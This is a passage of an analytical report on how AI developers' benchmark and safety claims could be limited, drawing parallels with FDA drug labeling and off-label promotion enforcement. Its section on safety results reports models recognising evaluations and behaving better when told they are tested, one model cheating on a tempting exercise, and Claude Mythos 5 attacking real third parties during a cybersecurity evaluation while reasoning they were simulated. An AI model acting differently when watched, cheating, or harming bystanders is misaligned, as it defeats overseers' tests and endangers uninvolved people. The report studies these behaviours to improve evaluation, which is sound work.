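Better statistics can't repair a test that measures the wrong thing. Reynolds cites a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues that documented weaknesses in construct validity (whether a test measures the quality it is said to measure) across 445 language-model benchmarks. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. A vendor could therefore advertise a 40% success rate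 on those tasks for an agent that scores only two percentage points higher than one that does nothing.

Benchmarks can also leave out most of the quality they are supposed to measure. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% the reliability of performance. None of it concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Good results on all of those benchmarks would not have justified an unqualified claim that a model was safe.

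Caban proposes calculating an evaluation's overall validity by multiplying the validity of each stage, so losses of 30%, 20% and 25% at three stages would leave 42%. The formula is a heuristic, and Caban could not quantify the grading stage for any of the five test setups examined. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning that errors accumulate than as a way to score benchmarks.

### Why safety results support less

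A developer who claims that a model can do something needs to show it happening. Safety claims are usually that something will not happen, and finding no harm in a test is weak evidence for this, especially if the harm is rare. Users also adapt to safeguards, so if 600 known tricks fail, people who want the forbidden answer will look for another and may share it.

A developer that wants to advertise a high score in mathematics has every reason to find the best prompts and tools, but one that wants to report that its model knows little about biological weapons benefits from careless testing, which can lower the score. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out that readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or weak elicitation (too little effort to draw out what the model can do). They also warn about developers who publish results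 only with the safeguards switched on.

Models can also recognize that someone is testing them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned that several properties that make AI systems easier to oversee are weakening. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This does not mean that the model changed its behavior in 96% of runs, or even that it decided each time that it was in a test. The result therefore does not support a headline that the model "faked" 96% of its safety tests, or a claim that it is "96% safe".

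How much a model's recognition of a test changes its behavior matters more, and developers have published less about it. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a real choice. It found them in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

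Telling a model that it is being tested can change its behavior, and an evaluator can measure the change by running the same test with and without that clue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with an exercise designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the exercise was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one artificial exercise, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But if the effect is common, a developer could get a much lower rate of misbehavior just by making it more obvious that the model is being tested.

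When a model suspects it is being tested, a bad result deserves more trust than a good one. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Developers should not dismiss a bad result because the model suspected a test and still advertise a good result obtained under the same suspicion.

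### Two attempts at reporting rules

Technical guides have mostly concentrated on running tests well. NAAIMES (2026), the guide from the international network of AI measurement institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, goes further. Its Practice 3.3 is titled "Report Qualified Claims", according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026). The draft advises evaluators to quantify their uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalizing too far from the test, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

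NIST released the guide as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The guide is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, who rarely have final approval over launch posts.

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is more specific. They wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies, and this first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. A report that follows it must:

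- explain which threat the test concerns, and which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out
- give the number and type of questions, a sample question with an answer, and the grading method
- name the exact model version, the active safeguards and the methods of elicitation
- report uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions
- compare the model with people, or explain why it does not
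- connect the results to a conclusion, state what would prove the conclusion wrong, and describe any notable disagreement about it

The requirement to state what conditions would prove the conclusion wrong is especially useful for advertising claims, because without it a company can call almost any score reassuring. The report must also disclose whether the developer registered these conditions in advance. For details that could help an attacker, such as sample questions about pathogens, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

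STREAM can be used to assess how well a test was reported, but not whether the test was good. A company could report a poor test in perfect detail. Getting developers to fill in the form is also a problem. Reuel and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted documentation that people must complete by hand, and they built a system to collect much of the information automatically.

### A scope statement for the 600 prompts

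A scope statement lists the conditions under which a result holds. It can be shorter than a STREAM report because its purpose is to limit what others may claim from the result. It would be useful even if no one has to approve it before publication. It can also appear alongside any wording that a benchmark's owner, such as the industry group MLCommons, already requires. The fields below follow from the problems described above, and the entries are invented for Pell's test.

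| Field | Entry for the 600-prompt test |
|---|---|
| System and version | Corvane 4, build of 2 June 2026, in the consumer app |
| Evaluator and funding | Pell, paid by Corvane |
| Quality measured | Whether an answer contains health advice likely to cause serious injury |
| Tasks and their source | 600 separate questions that nurses wrote about common complaints, none taken from real users |
| Language and users | English, adults in the United States |
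| Test setup | Default settings, no web search, one message and one attempt per question |
| Safeguards | Corvane's input and output filters on |
| Grading | Two doctors read every answer |
| Result | No harmful answers to 600 questions; the model declined to answer 40 |
| Uncertainty | 95% upper bound of 0.5% on similar questions, or up to 50,000 harmful answers in 10 million |
| Other runs | An earlier build gave 2 harmful answers to a different set of 600 questions |
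| Test recognition | The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 30 runs; Pell did not measure the effect |
| Date and expiry | Tested 8 to 12 June 2026; lapses when Corvane changes the model, the filters or the default settings |
| Not covered | Other languages, children, long conversations, deliberate attempts to get harmful advice, products without Corvane's filters |
| Claim supported | "In a June 2026 test paid for by Corvane, Corvane 4 gave no harmful answers to 600 health questions in English. The true rate on similar questions could be as high as 0.5%." |

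The supported claim is short enough for a sales slide, but Corvane's marketing staff would probably want to drop its second sentence. The first sentence would still be accurate on its own. However, a hospital manager who read only that sentence might well conclude that harmful answers almost never happen, which 600 questions are too few to show.

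## How does drug law limit claims to what was shown?

If Corvane sold drugs in the United States, its marketing staff would find it harder to drop that second sentence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would have approved a document that states what the product does, for whom and at what risk, and would judge the company's advertisements against it.

### From trial to label

A company tests a new drug in the laboratory and in animals before giving it to people. The first human trials are small and mainly test safety and dose. Later trials usually compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, randomly assigned to one or the other. Before these trials start, the researchers write down which outcome they will use to judge whether the drug worked, so that they can't pick a flattering one afterwards.

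FDA then decides whether the trials provide "substantial evidence". The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims under the conditions of use in the proposed labeling. FDA traditionally expected two successful trials, but since 1997 the law has expressly allowed it to accept one with other confirming evidence.

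A drug company has to write down its claim before FDA rules on the evidence. FDA (2018) explains in its guidance on statements consistent with a product's labeling that reviewers check whether the evidence supports the company's proposed conditions of use, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks under those conditions. If so, the proposed text becomes the approved label, which includes the drug's indication and runs to many pages for a prescription drug.

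A company that wants another indication for its drug must submit evidence for that use to the FDA. FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) gives two reasons. A drug proven to work for one use may not work for another, and punishing false claims afterwards comes too late for patients who have already taken the drug.

The same document describes how doctors once widely believed that drugs that suppress minor irregular heartbeats would help patients survive after a heart attack. When the National Institutes of Health ran a controlled trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at two and a half times the rate of those who did not. A regular heartbeat was a bad proxy for survival, as a benchmark score can be for the quality a customer cares about.

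### What the Ozempic label allows

Ozempic is a weekly injection of semaglutide, made by Novo Nordisk. Its label, posted as FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (revised May 2026), lists three approved uses and describes separate trials for each. The claims in the last column are invented.

| Approved use | Patients | Weekly maintenance dose | A claim that would go too far |
|---|---|---|---|
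| Better control of blood sugar, alongside diet and exercise | Adults with type 2 diabetes | 0.5, 1 or 2 mg | "Controls your blood sugar, whatever you eat" |
| Lower risk of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death | Adults with type 2 diabetes and established cardiovascular disease | No separate dose | "Prevents heart attacks in people with diabetes" |
| Lower risk of lasting decline in kidney function, kidney failure and cardiovascular death | Adults with type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease | 1 mg | "Half a milligram a week protects your kidneys" |

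Weight loss is not one of Ozempic's approved uses. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide for weight loss as Wegovy, which has its own label. The company can still tell doctors how much weight diabetic patients lost in its Ozempic trials, and does so on a web page for professionals, *Powerful glycemic control with compelling weight loss with Ozempic® (semaglutide) injection*. In notes under the results, it discloses that researchers did not formally test some of the differences between the 1 mg and 2 mg doses. The word "compelling" is promotional, but reporting that diabetic patients also lost weight is different from offering Ozempic to anyone who wants to lose weight.

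The claims a company may make also depend on the product's form. Ozempic also comes as tablets, which have a separate label. Novo Nordisk lists blood sugar control on its patient website as a use of both forms, and lists further uses for the injection alone. An AI company ignores this kind of distinction when it advertises its small model with its large model's score.

A label must also include findings that could hurt sales. Ozempic's begins with a boxed warning that semaglutide causes thyroid tumors in rodents and that nobody knows whether it does so in humans. The label also reports a two-year trial in which 3.0% of patients on Ozempic had complications of diabetic eye disease, against 1.8% on placebo. Among patients who already had eye disease, the figures were 8.2% and 5.2%, so an average for all patients would have hidden how much the risk depends on the patient's history.

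FDA also warns in the label that trial conditions vary too much for readers to directly compare side-effect rates across different drugs' trials, and that rates in practice may differ from those in the trials. OpenAI could have included a similar warning in its table of ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### An orange shirt and a gray one

Like the FTC, the FDA judges an advertisement by the impression it leaves, but the FDA can compare that impression with the drug's label. On 26 February 2026, the FDA sent Novo Nordisk an untitled letter, the agency's milder form of written objection, about an advertisement from the "There's Only One Ozempic" campaign (Fierce Pharma, *Novo lands another FDA untitled letter, this time for Apple-inspired Ozempic ad*). The advertisement presented Ozempic as the drug in its class with the most approved uses for adults with type 2 diabetes.

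The count may well have been right, but *FDA cites Novo Nordisk again for misleading GLP-1 ad* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that FDA objected because viewers with diabetes would think they qualified for all three uses, when two of them also require heart or kidney disease. Novo Nordisk had shown the full indications as text on the screen, but FDA replied that this was not enough to correct the impression the voiceover had created.

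FDA also said the ad implied that Ozempic was better than its competitors. The trials behind the heart and kidney indications had compared Ozempic only with a placebo, so they could not show that it was better than other drugs. As part of its evidence, the agency cited the vibrant orange shirt worn by the actor playing Ozempic and the dull gray worn by the actor playing the other drugs.

Three weeks earlier, FDA had also objected to two vague slogans, "live lighter" and "a way forward", in Novo Nordisk's television advertisement for the Wegovy pill, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Novo's Obesity Pill TV Ad Includes Misleading Claims, FDA Says* (2026). The agency thought the advertisement implied an advantage over other weight-loss drugs and benefits beyond losing weight. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists letters to two other companies,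 Johnson & Johnson and Sobi, dated the day after the Wegovy letter.

### How a sales pitch can make a lawful product unlawful

The limits on promotion depend on a product's intended use, which is the purpose the law treats it as having. Suppose FDA has approved a drug for severe asthma, and the maker's sales representatives start recommending it for mild asthma. The drug is the same, but FDA can now argue that the company intends a second use.

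The company then has two legal problems. First, a drug's labeling must contain adequate directions for its intended uses. *Drugs; adequate directions for use*, in the official online code of federal regulations (eCFR), defines these as directions that let a layperson use the drug safely for its intended purposes. This label has none for mild asthma, so the drug is "misbranded". Second, the company has never shown FDA that the drug works in mild asthma, so it is selling an unapproved new drug for that purpose. A device in a similar position can count as "adulterated", even if the factory made it well.

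FDA looks for the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling, a term used in the rule for devices, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses*. It infers this intent from labels, advertisements, salespeople's remarks and other circumstances, so a company can't rebut this evidence just by saying it privately intended something else. When FDA revised its rules in the Federal Register (2021), some commenters wanted it to consider only promotional claims. It refused, quoting a dissent in which four Supreme Court justices pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". The majority had left the question open.

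Under the revised rules, if a manufacturer learns that doctors prescribe its asthma drug for mild cases, that knowledge alone does not make mild asthma an intended use. But FDA may still consider it alongside other evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to this in *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market* (2022), because it worries that companies will hesitate to meet demand that doctors have created lawfully.

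Doctors are generally free to prescribe a drug off-label. They often do so because a patient has run out of approved treatments or has a disease for which there are none. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* explains that Congress wrote a similar freedom for devices into the statute. A salesperson, however, can't lawfully recommend an off-label use. The usual defense of this difference is that the doctor knows the patient and is responsible for the result, while the salesperson has a product to sell.

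FDA also argues that if a company could promote a drug for any use after proving one, it would have much less reason to run expensive trials of the others. But the restriction can also keep a manufacturer from sharing true and useful information about an unapproved use. Partly for this reason, American courts have limited enforcement on free-speech grounds.

### Adding to the label

A company may say things about an approved use that are not in the label. FDA's 2018 guidance, which is not binding, sets out three tests, and a statement must pass all of them to be consistent with the label:

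1. The statement does not conflict with the label on the indication, the patients, the limits and directions for use, or the dose.
2. Following the statement would not increase the potential for harm beyond what the label reflects.
3. The label's directions are enough for people to use the product safely and effectively in the way the statement suggests.

The first test rules out the obvious violations. A company whose drug is approved only for severe asthma can't promote it for mild asthma, and a company whose label requires a dose every 12 hours can't tell patients to take both doses in the morning.

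The other two deal with matters the label doesn't cover. In one of FDA's examples, a company suggests that owners can switch arthritic dogs immediately from a competitor's drug to its own. The company's label does not mention switching, so the suggestion does not conflict with it. But the competitor's label calls for a gap between the drugs because they can interact, so the advice adds a risk that the company's own label does not describe. In another example, a label allows doctors to adjust the dose for patients who tolerate the drug badly, and the company recommends a dosing schedule too low for the drug to work. That advice fails because people who followed it could not use the drug effectively.

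Companies may still report many results beyond those that supported approval. A company whose drug was approved on 24 weeks of data may report results over 18 months. It may also report results for women within the approved population, or a direct comparison with another drug for the same condition. For devices that reach the market through FDA's lighter clearance process, FDA asks whether the new claim is a change that needs another clearance, instead of applying the three tests.

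A statement can pass all three tests and still be misleading. FDA does not require the same proof for an additional claim as for approval, but the evidence must be scientifically and statistically sound, and the company must not overstate it. In one FDA example, a trial compares two asthma drugs, A and B, each with a placebo. Both work, and A's average improvement is larger, so its maker advertises A as superior. The claim concerns an approved use in approved patients, but the researchers had not designed the trial to compare A with B.

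In FDA's view, if a study cannot support a claim, disclosing the study's limitations does not correct the claim, so a footnote about the design would not help. The company has to change the claim itself. It could describe the trial and say prominently that the results do not show which drug is better. Developers of AI systems, by contrast, tend to put an unqualified comparison at the top of the page and the reasons to doubt it at the bottom.

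### Talking to doctors about unapproved uses

FDA's January 2025 guidance covers what companies tell health care providers about uses outside a product's label. If a company follows it, FDA does not intend to treat the communication, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance is final, but FDA has marked it "not for current implementation" while the White House Office of Management and Budget considers its paperwork requirements. FDA's web page for the guidance, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), still carried that notice in March 2026. FDA will announce in the Federal Register when implementation begins, according to McCarter & English's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications Regarding Unapproved Uses of Medical Products*.

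The conditions are strict:

- The audience is limited to health professionals who prescribe or administer products to individual patients.
- The company must share a published source, such as an unabridged, peer-reviewed article or a clinical guideline. It may add its own presentation of the source, if it labels the presentation as its own.
- The studies must be scientifically sound, and the company must stop sharing them if later research refutes them or the publisher retracts them.
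- The company must state that FDA has not approved the use and that nobody has established its safety and effectiveness. It must also give the approved uses, the serious risks, the study's limitations, any conflicting results from other sound studies, and the authors' financial ties to the company.
- The material must stay separate from ordinary promotion. FDA recommends separate emails and web pages, with no direct link from the advertisement to the article.

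The company's own presentation to doctors may not use celebrities, jingles, gifts or emotional appeals unrelated to the science (one of FDA's examples is "a basket of puppies"). FDA cites research showing that marketing techniques influence even highly educated professionals, regardless of how good the information is. For the same reason, an AI developer should not assume that a misleading slide is harmless because the customers are engineers.

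### Why "cleared" does not mean "approved"

Many medical devices reach the American market with FDA clearance rather than FDA approval. To get clearance, the manufacturer notifies FDA and shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Under a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.97, FDA's finding of equivalence is not official approval, and a manufacturer that implies that it is misbrands the device.

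An advertisement that calls a device "FDA approved" suggests that officials examined proof that it works, when they may mostly have examined its similarity to an older device. The regulation forbids the false impression of approval as well as the word "approved", so a company can't imply approval by putting FDA's logo next to a large green tick. No general rule of this kind protects a government institute from being described as having approved a chatbot that it only tested before release.

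The European Union limits device claims more directly. Under Article 7 of its Medical Device Regulation, sellers may not mislead users or patients about a device's purpose, safety or performance, whether through text, names, pictures or other signs. They may not:

- attribute functions or properties to the device that it lacks
- create a false impression about treatment or diagnosis
- fail to mention a likely risk of using the device as intended
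- suggest uses outside the intended purpose that went through the conformity assessment, the EU's check before sale.

The ban on suggesting other uses resembles the American rule on off-label promotion. But Article 7 bans the misleading claim itself, while the FDA usually has to argue that the claim created a new intended use and that the product is unlawful for that use.

These rules already cover AI when it is part of a medical device. In 2018, FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for "more than mild" diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. Its indication covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only one camera, the Topcon NW400. Advertising the software for children, for glaucoma or for use with a phone camera would have gone beyond the authorization.

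In January 2025, FDA issued draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices provide more detailed labels. These would explain what the AI does, what inputs it needs, how well it performed and on what data, and its known limitations. The draft includes an example of a model card. Many AI developers already publish model cards, but because their products have no approved indication, they can advertise well beyond what the cards report.

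A chatbot can also become a medical device because of what its seller says. American law defines a device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. A developer that advertised a general chatbot as a way to detect skin cancer in photographs would give the FDA evidence of that intention, even if the terms of service included the words "not for medical use".

### Sales material under the EU AI Act

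The EU AI Act uses a similar idea outside medicine. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Regulators determine that purpose from the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials and statements". A provider therefore can't document a system for a narrow use and market it for a much broader one.

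Suppose Corvane's instructions describe its product as a writing assistant, but its sales staff tell employers that it can rank job applicants. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the sales pitch could trigger duties on testing, documentation and human oversight that would not apply to a writing assistant. The provider of a high-risk system must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, with the metrics used and the circumstances that could affect it.

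The Act is stricter with customers than drug law is with doctors. If Corvane sells only a writing assistant and an employer uses it to rank applicants, the employer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the provider's duties, whereas a doctor who prescribes off-label does not become a drug manufacturer. But the Act generally allows a provider to advertise a further use if the provider meets the requirements for that use.

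The definition has applied since 2 February 2025, but it has little effect on high-risk systems until the duties attached to it apply. The original Act set those duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the current text of the Act before relying on either set of dates.

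### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

A developer can change a chatbot overnight, whereas a drug such as semaglutide stays the same molecule. FDA has partly solved this problem for AI in medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time. This works well for software that reads retinal photographs, because the manufacturer can rerun much the same test after every update, but nobody has a test that covers everything people do with a general-purpose model.

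A bigger difference is the number of uses. FDA first approved Ozempic in 2017, and nine years later it had three indications. Users can find new uses for a chatbot within hours. If developers could promote only uses that a regulator had approved one by one, they could not advertise most of what their products can do. A regulator could avoid this by approving a use as broad as "general assistance", but that would hardly limit what developers could claim. It seems more practical to limit specific claims about performance and safety, and to leave developers free to say that a model can do tasks such as writing poems.

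Drug regulators also have outcomes that nearly everyone accepts, such as death, stroke and kidney failure. Even so, it took a large trial to correct doctors' beliefs about irregular heartbeats. AI evaluators often still measure something convenient and hope that it tracks what matters. If a regulator had approved a claim based on the airline booking tasks that agents could pass by doing nothing, it would have endorsed a flawed score.

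Unlike a drug, a model may also notice that it is being tested. Patients and doctors can behave differently if they know who is getting the real drug, so researchers try to hide this from both groups. AI evaluators may have to hide the test from the model itself, as peralice's exercise suggested, and they have no dependable equivalent of a placebo.

Finally, a patient usually can't get Ozempic without a prescriber, who has the label and some training in how to read it. Most chatbot users have nobody in that role, and a general-purpose product has no short list of approved uses for such a person to check. This makes the drug system harder to copy, but it also makes accurate claims more important, because the advertisement may be the only description of the product that users see.

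FDA's argument about incentives applies fairly well despite these differences. If Corvane can write "safe" on the slide after 600 harmless answers, it has little commercial reason to pay for the far larger test needed to support a stronger claim.

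## What did enforcement against off-label promotion achieve, and where did courts stop it?

In July 1996, marketing staff at Parke-Davis, a division of the drug company Warner-Lambert, advised against seeking approval for using their epilepsy drug, Neurontin, to prevent migraines, because the application would come too close to the end of the patent. They recommended running trials only for publication, and publishing the results "if positive". Vedula, Goldman and colleagues found this advice in company documents made public through lawsuits (*Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, 2012).

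American prosecutors spent the next two decades trying to make such decisions less profitable. They recovered billions of dollars and exposed how the marketing worked, but it is much less clear that doctors changed what they prescribed. Courts also began to hold that the government can't punish a seller merely for true statements about an unapproved use. AI companies would rely on these rulings if a law restricted what they could say about their test results.

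### "Neurontin for everything"

FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993 only for use alongside other epilepsy drugs. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004), Warner-Lambert promoted it for several kinds of pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and many other conditions, including bipolar disorder, for which a placebo had worked at least as well in a trial. The company also promoted Neurontin as the only drug an epilepsy patient needed, after FDA had rejected that use. An instruction to staff included the phrase "Neurontin for everything", according to MM&M's *Neurontin whistleblower case reveals off-label promo*.

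Warner-Lambert paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" in Florida, in Hawaii and at the 1996 Olympics, where they did little consulting. Its "medical liaisons" often posed as scientific experts. When a speaker at a supposedly independent event planned some unfavorable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask about Neurontin's benefits. Steinman, Bero and colleagues (2006) found in *Narrative review* that the company also encouraged "key customers" among doctors to take part in its research. MDedge reported that after one such study, STEPS, the participating doctors prescribed more Neurontin, while a comparison group of neurologists did not.

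The company was just as selective about its evidence. Vedula and colleagues traced 21 company trials of four unapproved uses and found that eight were never published, including all six on pain from injured tissue. Eight of the 12 published reports they examined contained spin, such as emphasis on a secondary result when the main one had failed. In an earlier analysis summarized by NEJM Clinician, eight of 12 reports gave a different main outcome from the one the researchers had chosen in advance.

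One trial, Study 945-224, compared three doses of Neurontin with a placebo for nerve pain in diabetics. By February 2000 the company had an internal report showing no statistically significant benefit on the main outcome. A senior marketing manager wrote that from a marketing point of view they were "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative", and marketing staff wanted two trials with better results to be published first. The results did not appear until 2003, in a review that pooled them with four other trials and reported an overall benefit. A medical writing company had drafted the review around a list of "key messages", and the published article did not mention the writing company's role.

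These documents warrant some caution because plaintiffs' lawyers supplied many of them, and one of Vedula's co-authors had been their expert witness. Pfizer, which bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, denied trying to mislead doctors, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the emails.

The company distorted the evidence largely by choosing which trials to publish, when to publish them, and which outcomes to emphasize. A regulator who checked each article for false numbers would have missed much of this. An AI developer can distort evidence in the same way by running a dozen benchmarks and advertising the best three.

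### How a sales pitch became a false claim

David Franklin, one of the medical liaisons, left Parke-Davis and sued the company in August 1996 under the False Claims Act. The law lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes somebody else to submit one. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. The complaint stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case.

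Prosecutors needed several steps to connect a sales pitch to a false claim. Medicaid, the public insurance program for poorer Americans, generally paid for a drug only if FDA had approved the use or a recognized reference book supported it. If a salesperson persuaded a doctor to prescribe Neurontin for a use that met neither condition, and the pharmacy billed Medicaid, the government would argue that the company had caused a false claim, even if the doctor and the pharmacist had acted in good faith. Prosecutors could prove the company's part with marketing plans, training materials and bonus schemes, which insiders like Franklin knew how to find.

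In May 2004, Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $430 million: a $240 million criminal fine, $152 million for federal and state Medicaid losses, and $38 million for harm to consumers and a program to undo the marketing. Franklin received about $24.6 million. Pfizer accepted a compliance agreement that required it to train and supervise its sales staff and detect any further off-label marketing. The company also promised the states it would stop misrepresenting the scientific evidence on Neurontin, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Another Drug Maker Settles Up for Illegal Practices* (2004).

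The $430 million Neurontin settlement equaled about nine weeks of the drug's US sales, according to The Pink Sheet's *Neurontin Settlement Of $430 Mil. Is High For Off-Label Case* (2004). Critics usually conclude that the penalty was far too small, but some doctors would have prescribed Neurontin off-label without any encouragement, and nobody has established how many prescriptions the company's marketing caused. Depending on that number, the company paid either a small fraction of its gains or nearly three times the losses from the crime, which the plea agreement put at $150 million.

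Later settlements were larger. In 2009, Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, then a record for health care fraud in the United States. A subsidiary pleaded guilty over the painkiller Bextra, which salespeople had promoted for uses and doses that FDA had declined to approve on safety grounds. They were doing this while Pfizer was negotiating the Neurontin settlement, which suggests that enforcement was a weak deterrent.

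GlaxoSmithKline paid $3 billion in 2012 after promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18. Prosecutors said it had also helped to publish an article that misreported a failed trial in teenagers as a success. Squire Patton Boggs' *False Claims Act Focus April 2013* (2013) notes that the total also covered unreported safety data and alleged false price reporting, so the penalty for off-label promotion alone was smaller. The settlement tied executives' bonuses to continued compliance, according to the RPM Report's *Risperdal Settlement Shows False Claims Act Prosecutions Still Have Teeth After Caronia*.

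The table also includes Eli Lilly's settlement over the antipsychotic Zyprexa, with figures from *The effect of federal and state off-label marketing investigations on drug prescribing* (Wang, Studdert and colleagues, 2017). The rows are not comparable because their sales figures cover different things.

| Company and year | Main drugs | Payment | Sales, for scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner-Lambert, 2004 | Neurontin | $430 million | About $2 billion of off-label sales in 2004 alone |
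| Eli Lilly, 2009 | Zyprexa | $1.4 billion, plus over $290 million to states | $4.7 to $5.0 billion a year from Zyprexa |
| Pfizer, 2009 | Bextra, Geodon, Lyrica and others | $2.3 billion | About $48 billion for the whole company in 2008 |
| GlaxoSmithKline, 2012 | Paxil, Wellbutrin, Avandia | $3 billion | About $28 billion from these three drugs over the years in question |

### Who noticed

Insiders started virtually all major American cases. Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011), in *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, read 41 complaints by 55 whistleblowers, 71% of whom had been sales representatives. In 85% of the complaints, the company had allegedly promoted a drug for a disease other than the approved one. In 54%, it had allegedly promoted a variation of the approved use, such as treating a milder form of the disease or a younger patient. About three-quarters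 of the complaints described distorted presentations of the evidence, such as claims that one drug was better than another when nobody had compared them directly.

Many companies allegedly hid their off-label promotion. Some had their lawyers issue warnings against it that employees understood as cover for the company. One whistleblower said that training material carried "do not detail" labels, meaning that staff must not use it in sales visits, and that the company had designed the labels to peel off easily. These are allegations, and the sample contains only complaints that the Justice Department thought worth pursuing, so the percentages do not show how common each tactic was in the industry.

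In Britain, where an industry body handles complaints, rival companies started 57% of 74 off-label cases between 2003 and 2012, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*. The government's medicines regulator started none. AI companies also watch each other's claims closely, but a rival can only complain about what it can see, while an employee would know about the four runs that the company did not publish.

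### Did doctors prescribe differently?

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of United States prescriptions for 160 common drugs in 2001 were off-label, and that 73% of these had little or no scientific support. For Neurontin, 83% of use was off-label. These figures rely on a survey of office-based doctors.

Eguale and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec and reported in 2016 that the rate of adverse drug events was about 54% higher for off-label use without strong evidence than for approved use. Off-label use with strong evidence carried no clearly higher risk. This supports restricting unproven claims more than it supports restricting every claim that goes beyond a label.

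Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues (2011) tracked new Neurontin users in two state programs for older people to find out whether enforcement changed prescribing (*False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use*). Off-label use grew both after the company learned of the investigation and after the public did, although the researchers had expected it to slow each time. Just before the settlement, about five times as many patients were starting Neurontin for nerve pain or psychiatric disorders as for epilepsy.

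New prescriptions for Neurontin fell only after the settlement. They also fell for epilepsy, although the settlement gave doctors no reason to stop prescribing the drug for it. The researchers call this "weak evidence" of deterrence. Cheap generic versions and new competing drugs arrived at about the same time, so the settlement may not have caused the decline at all.

Wang and colleagues had a better natural experiment in the Zyprexa litigation, because some states joined the federal case against Eli Lilly, some sued separately and some did neither. If publicity from a state's own case reduced off-label prescribing, trends in the three groups should have diverged. The researchers found no such reduction. In the states that joined the federal case, the number of new off-label users had been falling before the settlement and leveled off or rose very slightly afterwards. Their data came from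 one commercial insurer with mostly younger members, so it probably included few patients with dementia, one of the uses at issue.

Elissa Philip Gentry averaged over several settlements and reached a more favorable result. According to her abstract, reproduced in Public Citizen's *Do False Claims Act suits deter off-label drug promotion?*, the settlements led to a significant drop in off-label use, and a lawsuit seemed to matter more than the publication of new scientific findings.

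All three studies measure prescriptions, but doctors may keep prescribing a drug out of habit long after a company stops promoting it. We also can't tell from these studies whether a settlement deterred other companies, which may be its most important effect. It seems safe to say that settlements returned money to the government and exposed bad practices, but often came too late to protect patients. Nearly eight years passed between Franklin's complaint and the Neurontin settlement. If enforcement against an AI claim took that long, the model would be obsolete before anyone corrected the advertisement.

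### Advertising and the First Amendment

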